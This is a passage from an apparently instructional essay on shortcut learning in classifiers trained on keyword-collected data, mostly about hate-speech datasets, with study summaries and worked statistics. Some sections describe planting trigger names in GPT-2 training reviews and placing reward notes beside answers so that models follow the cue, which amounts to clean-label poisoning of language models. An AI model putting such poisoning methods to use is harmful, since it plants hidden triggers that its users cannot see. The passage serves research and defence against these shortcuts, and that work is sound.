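The researchers set n_s to 1 and counted every word as indicative except stop words (such as "the" and "of") and punctuation. For AG News the median n_c is 27, so p = (1/28)^(1/27), or about 0.88, and r = 0.88 × (1 − 1/28), or about 0.85. The method deletes about 88% of a typical 39-word news item, leaving four or five words. In about 85% of cases, it deletes the seed word and keeps at least one other indicative word. Longer documents can lose even more of their words. The coarse New York Times task has a median n_c of 462, so p is about 0.987 and r is about 0.985. For the short reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, with an n_c of 13, r is only 0.76.

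Counting almost every word as indicative is generous. If only five words in an AG News item pointed to its class, deleting 88% of the text would succeed about 41% of the time, and the best deletion rate would be 70%. In the experiments, however, scores peaked at deletion rates of around 90% or higher, except on the datasets with short texts, where they peaked at somewhat lower rates, as the formula predicts.

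Random deletion beat seed deletion on four of the six datasets, so it must do something besides removing seed words. Training on many altered versions of a text is a known way to prevent overfitting. To separate the two effects, Dong and colleagues ran random deletion on both 20 Newsgroups tasks while always keeping the seed words. Scores fell well below those of ordinary random deletion, although the texts differed by only a word or two. When they removed all the seed words first and then deleted at random, scores were only slightly higher than with ordinary random deletion. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the seed words.

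Random deletion did not significantly improve results with X-Class, another method of labelling documents without people. X-Class uses a language model's representations to compare a document's overall meaning with the class names, rather than matching words. The researchers suggest that deletion didn't help because no seed word had produced the labels, so there was no link between a word and a label to break.

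### How rare a planted name can be

In seed matching, every labelled document contains a seed word, so the design can't show how often a word must appear before a classifier picks it up. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, measured this by planting actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell positive from negative reviews, using 24,862 two-sentence extracts. In a small share of the extracts, they replaced the actor's name with Morgan Freeman's if the review was positive and Adam Sandler's if it was negative. All the labels stayed correct. They repeated the experiment with three other pairs of names.

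They then tested each model on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the name. The table gives the accuracy of models trained with names planted in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72.

| Test reviews | Original name | Name planted in positive reviews | Name planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

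When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. At a share of 1%, or about 250 reviews, the models relied almost entirely on the name and got only 1% to 7% of negative reviews right when these contained the "positive" name. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews, accuracy on negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two of the four pairs of names and by less than one point for the other two.

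A name could lower accuracy even if it didn't always appear with the same label. At the 0.1% share, names that appeared with their usual label in 80% of cases (about 19 of 24 reviews) still lowered accuracy by an average of 4 points. The effect varied so much between names at this frequency that the average is a weak basis for any general threshold.

Query terms are much more common than this in a keyword-collected training set. In the forum's set of retrieved positives and random negatives, 5.8% of the posts contained a query term, and nearly all of those posts were positives. Judging by the GPT-2 result, that is more than enough for a classifier to learn the terms, even though every label is correct.

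The planted names are in one respect easier to deal with than query terms. The researchers inserted them without regard to the rest of the review, so the other words don't vary with the name. Query terms usually appear with related words, which a classifier can still use as a shortcut after the terms are deleted.

### Inside the model

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affected the prediction. GPT-2 processes text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information between word positions, and a small network then transforms the information at each position separately. The researchers ran a model on a review with a planted name, replaced one component's output with its output for a random name, and measured how much the prediction changed.

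Two parts of the model mattered most. The small network in the first layer added information to the name, and a few attention heads in the last layers moved that information, in a form that already favoured one label, to the position where the model gives its answer. When the researchers started from a random name and inserted only the signals that the planted name produces along this route, they reproduced 57% of the planted name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

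Switching off those attention heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by contradictory names from 30 points to 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. In this model, the shortcut was therefore largely separate from the rest of the sentiment classification, and the researchers could remove most of it without retraining.

That was easier for common names than for rare ones. With fewer planted reviews, the effect spread over more components, and at the lowest frequencies the most important head responded to planted names much as it did to random ones. The researchers also knew which name to look for, but a team auditing someone else's dataset may not.

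### Newer language models

BERT and GPT-2 are old and small, and a stronger model might rely more on the meaning of the text. An early test on larger models gave mixed results. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews, more often in those with higher ratings, and reversed the pattern in a second test set. BERT's macro-F1 was 0.63 on the normal test set and 0.31 on the reversed one. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, went from 0.56 to 0.46. But the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 fell from 0.72 to 0.16, a much larger drop than the 7-billion version's, so greater size did not by itself prevent a model from relying on the inserted word.

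In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice commonsense questions. Every training answer was correct, and the note "(Reward: 5)" followed the right option while "(Reward: 0)" followed each wrong one. When they moved the high score to a wrong option at test time, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time in the main comparison.

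Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" followed the shortcut just as closely, so the wording hardly mattered for learning it. In a smaller test on Qwen3 and Gemma, telling the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

Without notes, the trained models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On school mathematics questions, by contrast, accuracy without notes was 32% to 41% for models whose training notes were always right, compared with 81% to 87% for models whose notes were right half the time. Jia and Wu used different training settings for the two tasks, so they don't claim to know why the results differ.

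Part of the effect may have existed before the training. A Qwen3 model trained only on general instructions, without notes, followed a misleading note on 60% of questions. Training on the questions without notes may therefore suppress a tendency that training with notes leaves in place. A score beside an answer also looks like a hint, unlike a query term in a forum post.

Jia and Wu also varied how often the note marked the right answer. On the mathematics questions, the models began to follow the note strongly once it was right about 88% of the time for Llama, 89% for Qwen3 and 94% for Gemma. The nearest equivalent in a keyword-collected dataset is the precision of the rule "contains a query term". For the forum, this precision was 100% under query as label, 97% with retrieved positives and random negatives, and 23% under query then annotate. The first two figures are above all three models'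 thresholds, and the third is far below them.

A threshold from multiple-choice questions won't transfer exactly to a classifier of forum posts, but the comparison suggests a precaution that needs no further labelling. The moderators have already read 2,000 harmless posts that match the query. If they add 400 of these to the random negatives, the share of matching posts with a positive label falls from 97% to 59%, and if they add all 2,000, it falls to 23%.

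## Hate-speech datasets collected by keyword

Researchers don't plant the shortcuts in real datasets, so they have to find them by counting words, testing classifiers on posts from other sources and comparing datasets. Much of this work concerns two hate-speech datasets, one by Waseem and Hovy and one by Davidson and colleagues. Both were built by searching for keywords and then annotating the results, but classifiers trained on them make different kinds of errors.

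### Football in the Waseem and Hovy tweets

Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a classifier that works mainly from individual words, on six abuse datasets and scored it on held-out posts from each. They counted abuse as explicit if it contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, and they expected lower scores on datasets with less explicit abuse. Waseem and Hovy's dataset was an exception. Only 44% of its abusive tweets were explicit, but the classifier's macro-F1 was 80.5, compared with 71.8 on Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, where 51% of the abuse was explicit.

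To explain the high score, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and abuse occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, abuse) = log [P(word and abuse) / (P(word) × P(abuse))].

About 35% of the tweets were abusive, so the fraction can be at most 1/0.35, or about 2.8, which is its value for any word found only in abusive tweets. The top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" came eighth. In the dataset by Founta and colleagues, which also comes from Twitter but is much closer to a random sample, the top ten words were all swear words, insults or slurs.

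Waseem and Hovy's dataset contained many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, a lot of them sexist, but very few ordinary tweets about football. The word "football" was therefore a strong predictor of abuse within the dataset. "CBS" and "Hollywood" also predicted abuse in Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In a Facebook dataset by Kumar and colleagues, common Arabic personal names were associated with abuse. Kumar's team had chosen pages on contentious topics rather than searching for words, so these associations can arise without keyword searches.

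Wiegand and colleagues then ran the Waseem and Hovy classifier on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. At most 25 of the 350 flagged tweets were therefore abusive, so the classifier's precision was at most about 7% and its false-positive rate was at least 68%. The paper doesn't report how often the classifier flagged tweets without these words. Because 35% of its training data was abusive, it may flag many of those too, so the test doesn't show how much of the 70% was due to the words "football" and "sport".

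### Query words and topic words

A second experiment tested the words more directly. The researchers deleted some of them from the whole dataset, then trained and tested FastText again.

| Words deleted | Macro-F1 | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | |
| The 17 query words | 76.3 | 4.2 |
| 25 topic words, such as "announcer" and "football" | 74.7 | 5.8 |

The query words helped the classifier even though the search retrieved both abusive and harmless tweets. Some query words, such as "WomenAgainstFeminism", were more common in abusive tweets, and others, such as "gamergate", were more common in harmless ones, much as "GPS tracker" and "spyware" differed in the forum example.

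Deleting the topic words lowered performance more than deleting the query words, but the two deletions aren't directly comparable. The researchers picked the 25 topic words from the 100 words most strongly tied to abuse, whereas the query words were the ones Waseem and Hovy had searched for. There were also more topic words, and performance fell by almost the same amount per deleted word, 0.23 points for topic words and 0.24 for query words. The experiment therefore shows that words nobody searched for can matter at least as much in total as query words, but not that a typical topic word is a stronger shortcut than a typical query word. A team that deletes only its query terms will leave all the topic words in place.

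Both drops in score probably understate how much the classifier relied on such words, because it could switch to related ones. Even without the 25 topic words, it scored higher on this dataset than on Warner and Hirschberg's or Kumar's. Wiegand and colleagues say more biased words remained, because the cutoff at the top 100 was arbitrary.

### Three accounts wrote most of the abuse

Football may have become tied to abuse through a few prolific accounts rather than through keyword search. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 1,915 (99%) of the racist tweets and two others wrote 2,268 (more than 70%) of the sexist ones. These three accounts produced about three quarters of all the abuse in the dataset. A classifier could do well on held-out tweets by learning the three writers' styles and favorite topics.

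The 500 football tweets help a little here. They were new tweets chosen by subject, and the same three accounts probably didn't write many of them, so the classifier was not just recognising people whose tweets it was trained on. But it may have learned to associate football with abuse because a few prolific accounts kept returning to the subject. This is plausible because "football" was not one of the query words, and Waseem and Hovy had searched for users as well as terms.

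The author skew may explain where the shortcut came from without changing what the classifier learned. This matters for new datasets because better query terms won't help if a few accounts cause the problem. Wiegand and colleagues recommend limiting the number of posts per author, but they did not repeat their tests with such a limit, which could have separated the effect of the authors from that of the query terms. The 2022 survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes an attempt at such a limit by Arango, Pérez and Poblete in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*.

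### Scores on other people's datasets

Wiegand and colleagues also tested each of their six classifiers on the other five datasets, because a shortcut learned from one dataset should rarely work in another. The averages below are calculated from their results. "Boosted" means the dataset's builders drew a random sample and then raised its share of abuse.

| Training data | How its builders chose posts | Macro-F1 on the same dataset | Average on the other five | Range |
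|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | Boosted random sample | 88.2 | 69.7 | 60.3–85.8 |
| Founta | Boosted random sample | 87.3 | 69.4 | 61.3–84.7 |
| Razavi | Boosted random sample | 83.3 | 65.6 | 60.2–73.3 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Query words | 80.5 | 58.4 | 53.0–61.7 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | Topic-biased selection | 71.8 | 54.9 | 49.3–61.8 |
| Kumar | Pages on chosen topics | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.7–69.3 |

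The Waseem and Hovy classifier lost 22 points on average, more than any other. Its score of 60.9 on the Founta dataset is poor, since a classifier that labeled every post harmless would score 46. Wiegand and colleagues conclude that its good score on its own dataset came from bias in the data.

That is probably right, but the table also reflects other differences between the datasets. The researchers merged every kind of abuse into one label, so a classifier trained on sexist and racist tweets had to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia editors. The classifier trained on the Founta data, which were sampled almost randomly, scored only 61 to 66 on the three datasets with topic-based selection. The Kumar classifier lost just 8 points, although its builders had also chosen topics. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) removed one of these differences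 by applying the sampling strategies within a single large dataset. It found that the source of the text could matter more than the sampling method.

Testing across time also keeps the source and the definition of abuse the same. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) compares random splits of several datasets with chronological ones, in which a classifier is trained on older posts and tested on newer ones. Performance fell over time, mostly because the topics had changed. *DefVerify* (2024) instead tests whether classifiers reflect their dataset's own definition of hate speech. For most of the six widely used datasets it covers, the models failed to recognise aspects of hate speech that the definition explicitly mentions. Neither result isolates keyword search as the cause, but both support the suspicion that these classifiers learn something narrower than the target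 concept.

### Keyword intensity and keyword dependency

Davidson's dataset looks like a worse case than Waseem and Hovy's, because its builders searched for words from a lexicon of hate speech. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) compared it with Founta's dataset and with AbuseEval, a relabelled collection whose builders had searched largely for phrases that aren't offensive in themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control". Yin and Zubiaga's keywords were 1,532 terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of slurs, and 298 swear words.

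They distinguish keyword intensity, the share of all posts that contain a keyword, from keyword dependency, which is how strongly the presence of a keyword predicts the label. Davidson's dataset has by far the highest intensity, with a keyword in 24,563 of its 24,783 posts. They measure dependency with the chi-squared statistic, using a table that counts posts by label and by whether they contain a keyword. The statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected over the table's cells, where the expected count is the number of posts there would be if keywords and labels were unrelated. For example, 17% of Davidson's posts are harmless, so about 37 of the 220 posts without a keyword would be expected to be harmless. The actual number is 171, which adds 486 to the total.

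Doubling the number of posts while keeping the same proportions doubles chi-squared, and Founta's dataset is seven times as large as AbuseEval. Dividing chi-squared by the number of posts, N, and taking the square root removes the effect of dataset size and gives a value between 0 and 1 for these tables. The table shows this value and other figures calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's counts. "Harmful" covers posts labelled abusive, hateful or offensive.

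| | Davidson | AbuseEval | Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 24,783 | 14,100 | 99,996 |
| Posts with a keyword | 99% | 15% | 32% |
| Chi-squared | 619 | 1,831 | 57,343 |
| √(chi-squared / N) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Harmful, among posts with a keyword | 84% | 72% | 83% |
| Harmful, among posts without one | 22% | 26% | 8% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label | 83.2% | 67.1% | 67.9% |
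| Accuracy of the rule "keyword means harmful" | 83.7% | 73.4% | 88.8% |

After the correction, keywords still predict the labels least in Davidson's dataset and most in Founta's. The last two rows show that learning to spot keywords would raise a classifier's accuracy by 21 points on Founta's data, 6 on AbuseEval and half a point on Davidson's.

The low dependency in Davidson comes mostly from the dataset's design, in which harmful and harmless posts both match the query, as in the forum's query-then-annotate set. The harmful shares of posts with and without keywords differ by 61 percentage points, compared with 45 in AbuseEval, but only 220 posts lack a keyword, so the difference hardly affects the dataset as a whole. Even if all 220 had been harmless, the corrected figure would have been only 0.21.

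### Fewer false alarms on harmless keywords

Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each dataset and tested it on held-out posts from the same dataset. The Founta model wrongly flagged harmless posts containing a keyword most often, and the Davidson model did so much less often than the other two. The Davidson model also recognised harmless posts about equally well with or without a keyword.

Neither the number nor the share of matched negatives can explain the difference. Founta's dataset has 5,517 harmless posts with a keyword and Davidson's has 3,992, and about one keyword post in six is harmless in both. The datasets differ in the rest of their negatives. In Founta's dataset, 92% of the harmless posts contain no keyword, so a classifier can get nearly all the harmless posts right by checking for one. In Davidson's dataset, only 4% contain no keyword, so a classifier has to use something else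 to improve its score.

Yin and Zubiaga attribute more of this to the annotation instructions. Davidson's crowd workers received a paragraph explaining each label and a warning not to judge by words alone. Founta's crowd workers were given brief definitions, and the researchers settled the labels only after exploratory rounds. AbuseEval had experts use a decision tree to separate abuse from merely offensive language. Clear instructions must help, because collecting posts by keyword and then annotating them works only if annotators consider more than the keyword. If Davidson's annotators had marked every post with a slur as hateful, the labels would have reproduced the keyword search.

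The counts, however, give only weak support for a large effect. Davidson's annotators judged 16% of keyword posts harmless and Founta's 17%, though they judged different posts. The instructions may have had more effect on where annotators drew the line between hateful and offensive. Yin and Zubiaga describe a friendly tweet with a reclaimed slur that Founta's annotators labelled hateful. Davidson's annotators consistently labelled similar tweets offensive, so neither group called them harmless.

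The Davidson model's advantage may also be limited. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses a shorter list that separates identity slurs from other swear words. In Davidson's dataset, the harmful label had a correlation of about 0.43 with identity slurs and 0.26 with the other swear words. Although the presence of any keyword is almost no help to a classifier in predicting the label there, the specific keyword can help considerably.

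In the same paper, a classifier trained on Davidson's data flagged 57% of harmless test tweets containing an identity slur and 64% of those containing another swear word. A classifier trained on Founta's data flagged 65% of the latter group, so the two did equally badly on ordinary swearing. The Davidson percentages match 4 out of 7 and 7 out of 11, so they may rest on a handful of tweets. If harmless tweets with strong words are that rare, most of the 3,992 harmless keyword posts probably contain milder words. Yin and Zubiaga acknowledge that some terms on their list also have an innocent meaning. Their model may have avoided false alarms mainly by learning which listed words are usually innocent, which is useful but much easier than telling a friendly slur from a hostile one.

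### The 22 hateful posts without a keyword

Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful posts in Davidson's dataset contain no keyword. Setting aside a tenth of the data for testing would put about two of these posts in the test set, too few to estimate recall on hateful posts without keywords. The 20 left for training are very few to learn from.

Judging by the other datasets, a query made of slurs leaves out a large part of what annotators would call abuse. In Founta's dataset, 2,292 of 4,965 hateful posts (46%) contain no keyword, and in AbuseEval, 2,163 of 2,927 abusive posts (74%) contain none. These percentages aren't estimates for Twitter as a whole, because both teams also selected their posts. AbuseEval also defines abuse more broadly than hate speech.

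All three BERT models tended to classify harmful posts without keywords as harmless. They were more likely to miss these posts than to flag innocent uses of keywords. The Davidson model also sometimes labelled harmless posts without keywords offensive, which the other two seldom did. Its whole dataset contained only 220 off-query posts, so training taught it little about how to treat the rest of Twitter.

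The Davidson model scored a macro-F1 of 0.75 on its own dataset, but only 0.48 on AbuseEval and 0.63 on Founta. The relatively good result on Founta is due in large part to posts with keywords, which are common in both datasets. Yin and Zubiaga warn that overall scores hide this effect, because the many explicit posts outweigh the few harmful posts without keywords. They think searching for slurs can even be a good way to collect data for communities where people often use reclaimed slurs, provided the builders add enough harmful posts without slurs.

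### Do newer models avoid the problem?

FastText and BERT are old models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the football test or of Yin and Zubiaga's comparison on a current language model. Recent work on related questions is mixed. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tests models that turn text into a list of numbers for a classifier. The larger models did better when trained on one dataset of implied hate speech and tested on others. This is encouraging because slurs help least in detecting implied hate, but a smaller drop in performance between datasets doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on topics.

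*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that small trained classifiers are still the relevant kind for deployment. It cites a comparison on 16 text-classification datasets in which they beat generative models given only a few examples in the prompt on most tasks. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports limited progress towards hate-speech models that work well outside their own domain, and attributes this to the habit of treating each dataset in isolation.

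### Measuring selection before anyone labels the posts

Ranking words by PMI requires labels, so a team can't use it to detect a skewed collection before paying to label it. *Comparative Evaluation of Label-Agnostic Selection Bias in Multilingual Hate Speech Datasets* (Ousidhoum, Song and Yeung, 2020) proposes two measures that use only the posts and a list of keywords, and applies them to eleven datasets in seven languages.

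They first run a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same posts and treats each group as a topic. They then compare every word in a topic with every keyword, using numerical representations in which words with related meanings lie close together. For a topic t with n words w and a list of m keywords k,

Sim₁(t) = (1 / nm) × Σ Σ similarity(w, k),

and the measure B₁ is the average of Sim₁ over all topics. B₂ uses the highest similarity in each topic in place of the mean. If a topic of two words and a list of two keywords give similarities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the topic contributes 0.45 to B₁ and 0.9 to B₂. B₁ thus measures how closely a collection's subjects resemble the search list in general, and B₂ whether the keywords themselves turn up among its topics.

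The scores differed little. Replacing a general list of hate-related words with the builders' actual search terms changed the scores by at most 0.03 for Waseem and Hovy's dataset and for an Arabic one about religious groups. Ousidhoum and colleagues take this as a sign that hate-speech datasets resemble each other despite their different collection methods, but it could equally mean that the measures are not sensitive to the query. In a version restricted to tweets labeled harmful, Founta's and Waseem and Hovy's datasets both scored 0.26 or 0.27, although their ten most abuse-related words are enough to distinguish them. The paper gives no scores for a random sample of posts, so a builder cannot tell which scores should cause concern.

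The idea behind the scores may be more useful than the scores themselves. Ousidhoum and colleagues suggest checking the collection at the end of each search round, while the query is still easy to change. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) recommends reading the topics that a topic model extracts. Someone who did this for the Waseem and Hovy tweets might well have noticed the football commentators, and could then have checked whether the collection held any ordinary football tweets.

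### Repairing a finished dataset

Many teams inherit a dataset and can't repeat the search. In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) tried to repair four existing datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. They deliberately chose datasets whose builders had avoided selecting posts by keyword; the Twitter dataset was Founta's. The 200 word pieces most strongly associated with hate across the four still included misleading ones, such as "muslims", "women", "people", "country" and "kids". Avoiding keyword search therefore does not remove shortcuts, partly because hateful posts mention the groups they attack.

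The researchers trained BERT after masking the neutral identity words, which means replacing them with a single placeholder. They tested each model on its own dataset and the other three. Masking lowered the false-positive rate on harmless posts with identity words in all 16 combinations, and by at least half in seven of them. For example, the Twitter-trained model's rate on Stormfront fell from 40% to 12%. But macro-F1 fell in 14 of the 16 combinations, by as much as six points, because the identity words had also helped the models find real hate. Masking misleading words unrelated to identity, such as "people", gave mixed results. Ramponi and Tonelli propose that dataset builders publish the words most strongly associated with each label along with the data, so that later users know what to check.

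Like masking, one of the methods in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* requires a list of suspect words. The researchers trained two models together on Founta's data. One received only how often the listed words occurred, while the other, RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, received the whole tweet. Because the first model already accounted for what the listed words could predict, learning them reduced the second model's training error less. The researchers then kept only the second model. This method cut the false-positive rate on harmless tweets with swear words from 65% to 44%, but accuracy on ordinary test tweets fell from 94% to 90%.

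They also tried filters that need no list and instead drop training posts that a model classifies too easily. The best of these kept accuracy at 94% but left the false-positive rate on swear words at 62%. On hand-written sentences in which the toxic ones contained almost no swear words, the two-model method improved on ordinary training and the filters did not, though none of the models did well.

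Correcting labels worked better for one kind of error. Founta's annotators had often labelled tweets in African American English toxic when they would have judged the same message harmless in another dialect. The researchers had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite such tweets in white-aligned English, and changed the label to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. False alarms on harmless tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, the lowest rate of any method they tried. The researchers warn against using the automatic rewriting in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect.

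Masking, filtering and relabelling all work with the posts that a team already has. Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random tweets that contain the suspect words. Since at most 5% of the 500 football tweets were abusive, nearly all the added tweets would be non-abusive examples containing those words, which the Waseem and Hovy data lacked. At 50 cents a tweet, labelling 500 would cost $250, far less than finding the harmful posts that the query missed.

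## Performance on random samples of real posts

Testing a classifier on another team's dataset can expose a shortcut, but if that team also collected posts by keyword, its dataset will lack many of the same posts. A held-out part of the original collection contains no harmful posts that fail to match the query, so a classifier that finds 95% of the harmful posts matching the query and no others gets the same recall as one that finds 95% of all harmful posts. The forum moderators need test posts drawn without the query to tell these two classifiers apart.

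*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that the service had a precision of 0.837 on 1,000 posts it had labelled, and a recall of 0.222 on 1,000 random posts from the public stream. Recall can't be measured on the labelled posts alone, because they exclude the posts the service failed to label. The recall figure is rough, since it rests on only about 27 unsafe posts if 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, as in the Bluesky sample of Majumdar and colleagues.

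### Thirty thousand random tweets from Nigeria

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) tested the same classifiers on selected tweets and on random ones. They searched 2.2 billion tweets by users in Nigeria for 89 hate words and the names of 12 communities that are often attacked. They added random tweets that mentioned each community so that a classifier would not treat the name itself as hateful. The resulting training set had 1,607 tweets.

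They collected another 2,405 by active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training data. They trained a classifier on the keyword sample, ran it on 100 million tweets, had people label 100 of the high-scoring tweets, added these to the training set and repeated the cycle 25 times.

Three of the team's four Nigerian annotators labelled each tweet. They also labelled 30,000 random tweets and found 49 hateful ones (0.16%). About 94% of these 49 contained no seed keyword, compared with 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample. "Seed keyword" must mean a hate word here, because every tweet in the keyword sample contains a hate word or a community name. Searching for the 89 hate words alone would therefore have had a recall of about 6%.

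The researchers scored the models by average precision, which is the mean of the precision measured at each hateful tweet in a model's ranking. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of tweets that are hateful. The table gives the mean score of 13 models trained on the NaijaHate data and the score of NaijaXLM-T, which the researchers had adapted to Nigerian tweets. The "top-scored" set consists of new tweets that at least one model had scored highly.

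| Test set | Share hateful | Average of 13 models | NaijaXLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets | over 25% | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| Top-scored tweets | 50% | 81.9% | 89.3% |
| Random tweets | 0.16% | 20.9% | 33.7% |

A model trained on HateXplain, a dataset of American posts, did far worse, scoring 84.2% on held-out posts from that dataset but 0.6% on the random Nigerian tweets. It gave high hate scores to tweets with a common Hausa greeting because one word of the greeting is spelled like an antisemitic slur.

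### What rarity alone does to precision

Precision also falls when the target posts are rare, so these drops do not by themselves show that the models had learned the wrong words. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and moderators run it on 100,000 posts.

| | Harmful posts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% harmful | 30,000 | 24,000 | 1,400 | 94% |
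| 0.5% harmful | 500 | 400 | 1,990 | 17% |
| 0.5% harmful, recall down to 30% | 500 | 150 | 1,990 | 7% |

Rarity alone causes precision to fall from 94% to 17%. The last row adds the effect of learned vocabulary, assuming that the classifier misses most off-query positives. Precision falls by another 10 points, but recall suffers more. A team can separate the two effects by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on the random sample, then using the method described in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) to calculate precision at any prevalence.

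The Nigerian results allow a rough version of this calculation. Moderators who reviewed the top-scoring 1% of the random tweets would catch about 60% of the hateful ones. About 29 of the 300 tweets they reviewed would be hateful, giving a precision of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.9%. With the same error rates, precision would be 97% on a test set that was 30% hateful. The rarity of hateful tweets can therefore explain most of the difference in precision, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause. Average precision also depends on prevalence, and *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, warns against comparing it across collections with different prevalence.

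The 60% recall is encouraging because only about three of the 49 hateful tweets contained a hate word, so at least 26 of the 29 that the model caught contained none. A trained classifier can therefore find hateful posts without the query's keywords, at least when active learning has supplied some for training. However, reviewing the top 10% raised recall only to 76%, so about 12 hateful tweets ranked below 3,000 others, and rarity does not explain those misses.

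Tonneau and colleagues also cut the keyword sample and the active-learning sample to the same size and class balance, trained models on each, and tested them on the random tweets. The models trained on the active-learning sample did consistently better, and rarity cannot explain the difference because the test set was the same. The active-learning sample contained far more hateful tweets without hate words (72.5% against 7.5%), but its negatives differed too. Active learning picks tweets that the current model scores highly, so many of the negatives are tweets that the model wrongly flagged as hateful. The experiment therefore shows that the keyword sample was the worse training set, but not how much of the difference came from its shortage of hateful tweets without hate words.

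### One day of tweets in eight languages

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 240,000 tweets, all from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. Three annotators labelled each set after practising until they agreed well, and all three gave the same label to 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

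Across models and places, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets. An Indonesian classifier fell from 90.2% on the academic data to 3.5% on the random tweets, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, fell only from 40.1% to 37.7% on French. Besides rarity, overlap between training and test data may have widened some of the gaps. The academic test sets combined all the available datasets for a language, so they may have included posts a classifier had trained on.

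The most prominent false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no group, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set. Offensive tweets share swear words with hateful ones and were 2.5 to 19 times as common, so a classifier that relies on such words produces many false alarms. Other false alarms were tweets that quoted hateful language to question it, or replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

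Among the hateful tweets missed because they scored below the top 1%, attacks on political groups were over-represented in 10 of the 12 sets and attacks based on gender in 7. Attacks on religious groups were under-represented in 10. Academic datasets contain relatively little political hate and a relatively large amount of religious hate. Average precision was higher where the targets covered by academic datasets matched those in the random tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data made no significant difference.

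That fits the idea that classifiers miss what the dataset builders never searched for, but there are two other explanations. HateDay counts attacks on political groups as hate speech, while the NaijaHate guidelines do not list political affiliation among the protected characteristics, so some of the misses may come from different definitions rather than a poor query. The correlation also comes from only 12 sets, and the highest score came from India, where hate was most common and a high average precision was easiest to reach.

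Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain, since the number of hateful tweets per set ranged from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India. The language models they tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 with 8 billion parameters each, are also small by current standards. The researchers asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This put the models at a further disadvantage, because only four scores were possible and many tweets tied.

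### Collecting hate speech without a word list

Rahman and colleagues used classifiers instead of a word list to select tweets for labeling, following a method from search-engine research called pooling. They trained five kinds of model on each of five earlier datasets, at least four of which came from keyword searches, and ran the resulting 25 classifiers on 13.6 million random tweets. Any tweet that at least one classifier scored highly went into a pool, and they drew the tweets to label from that pool.

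Rahman and colleagues report that existing models did much worse on the new dataset. But they retrained three existing designs on 80% of the new data and tested them on the rest, rather than testing classifiers that were already trained. The table shows how BERT did on test tweets with and without a word from a list of slurs and swear words. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores.

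| Test tweets | Hateful | Harmless | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed word | 119 | 518 | 55% | 17% | 42% |
| Without one | 15 | 294 | 27% | 4% | 27% |

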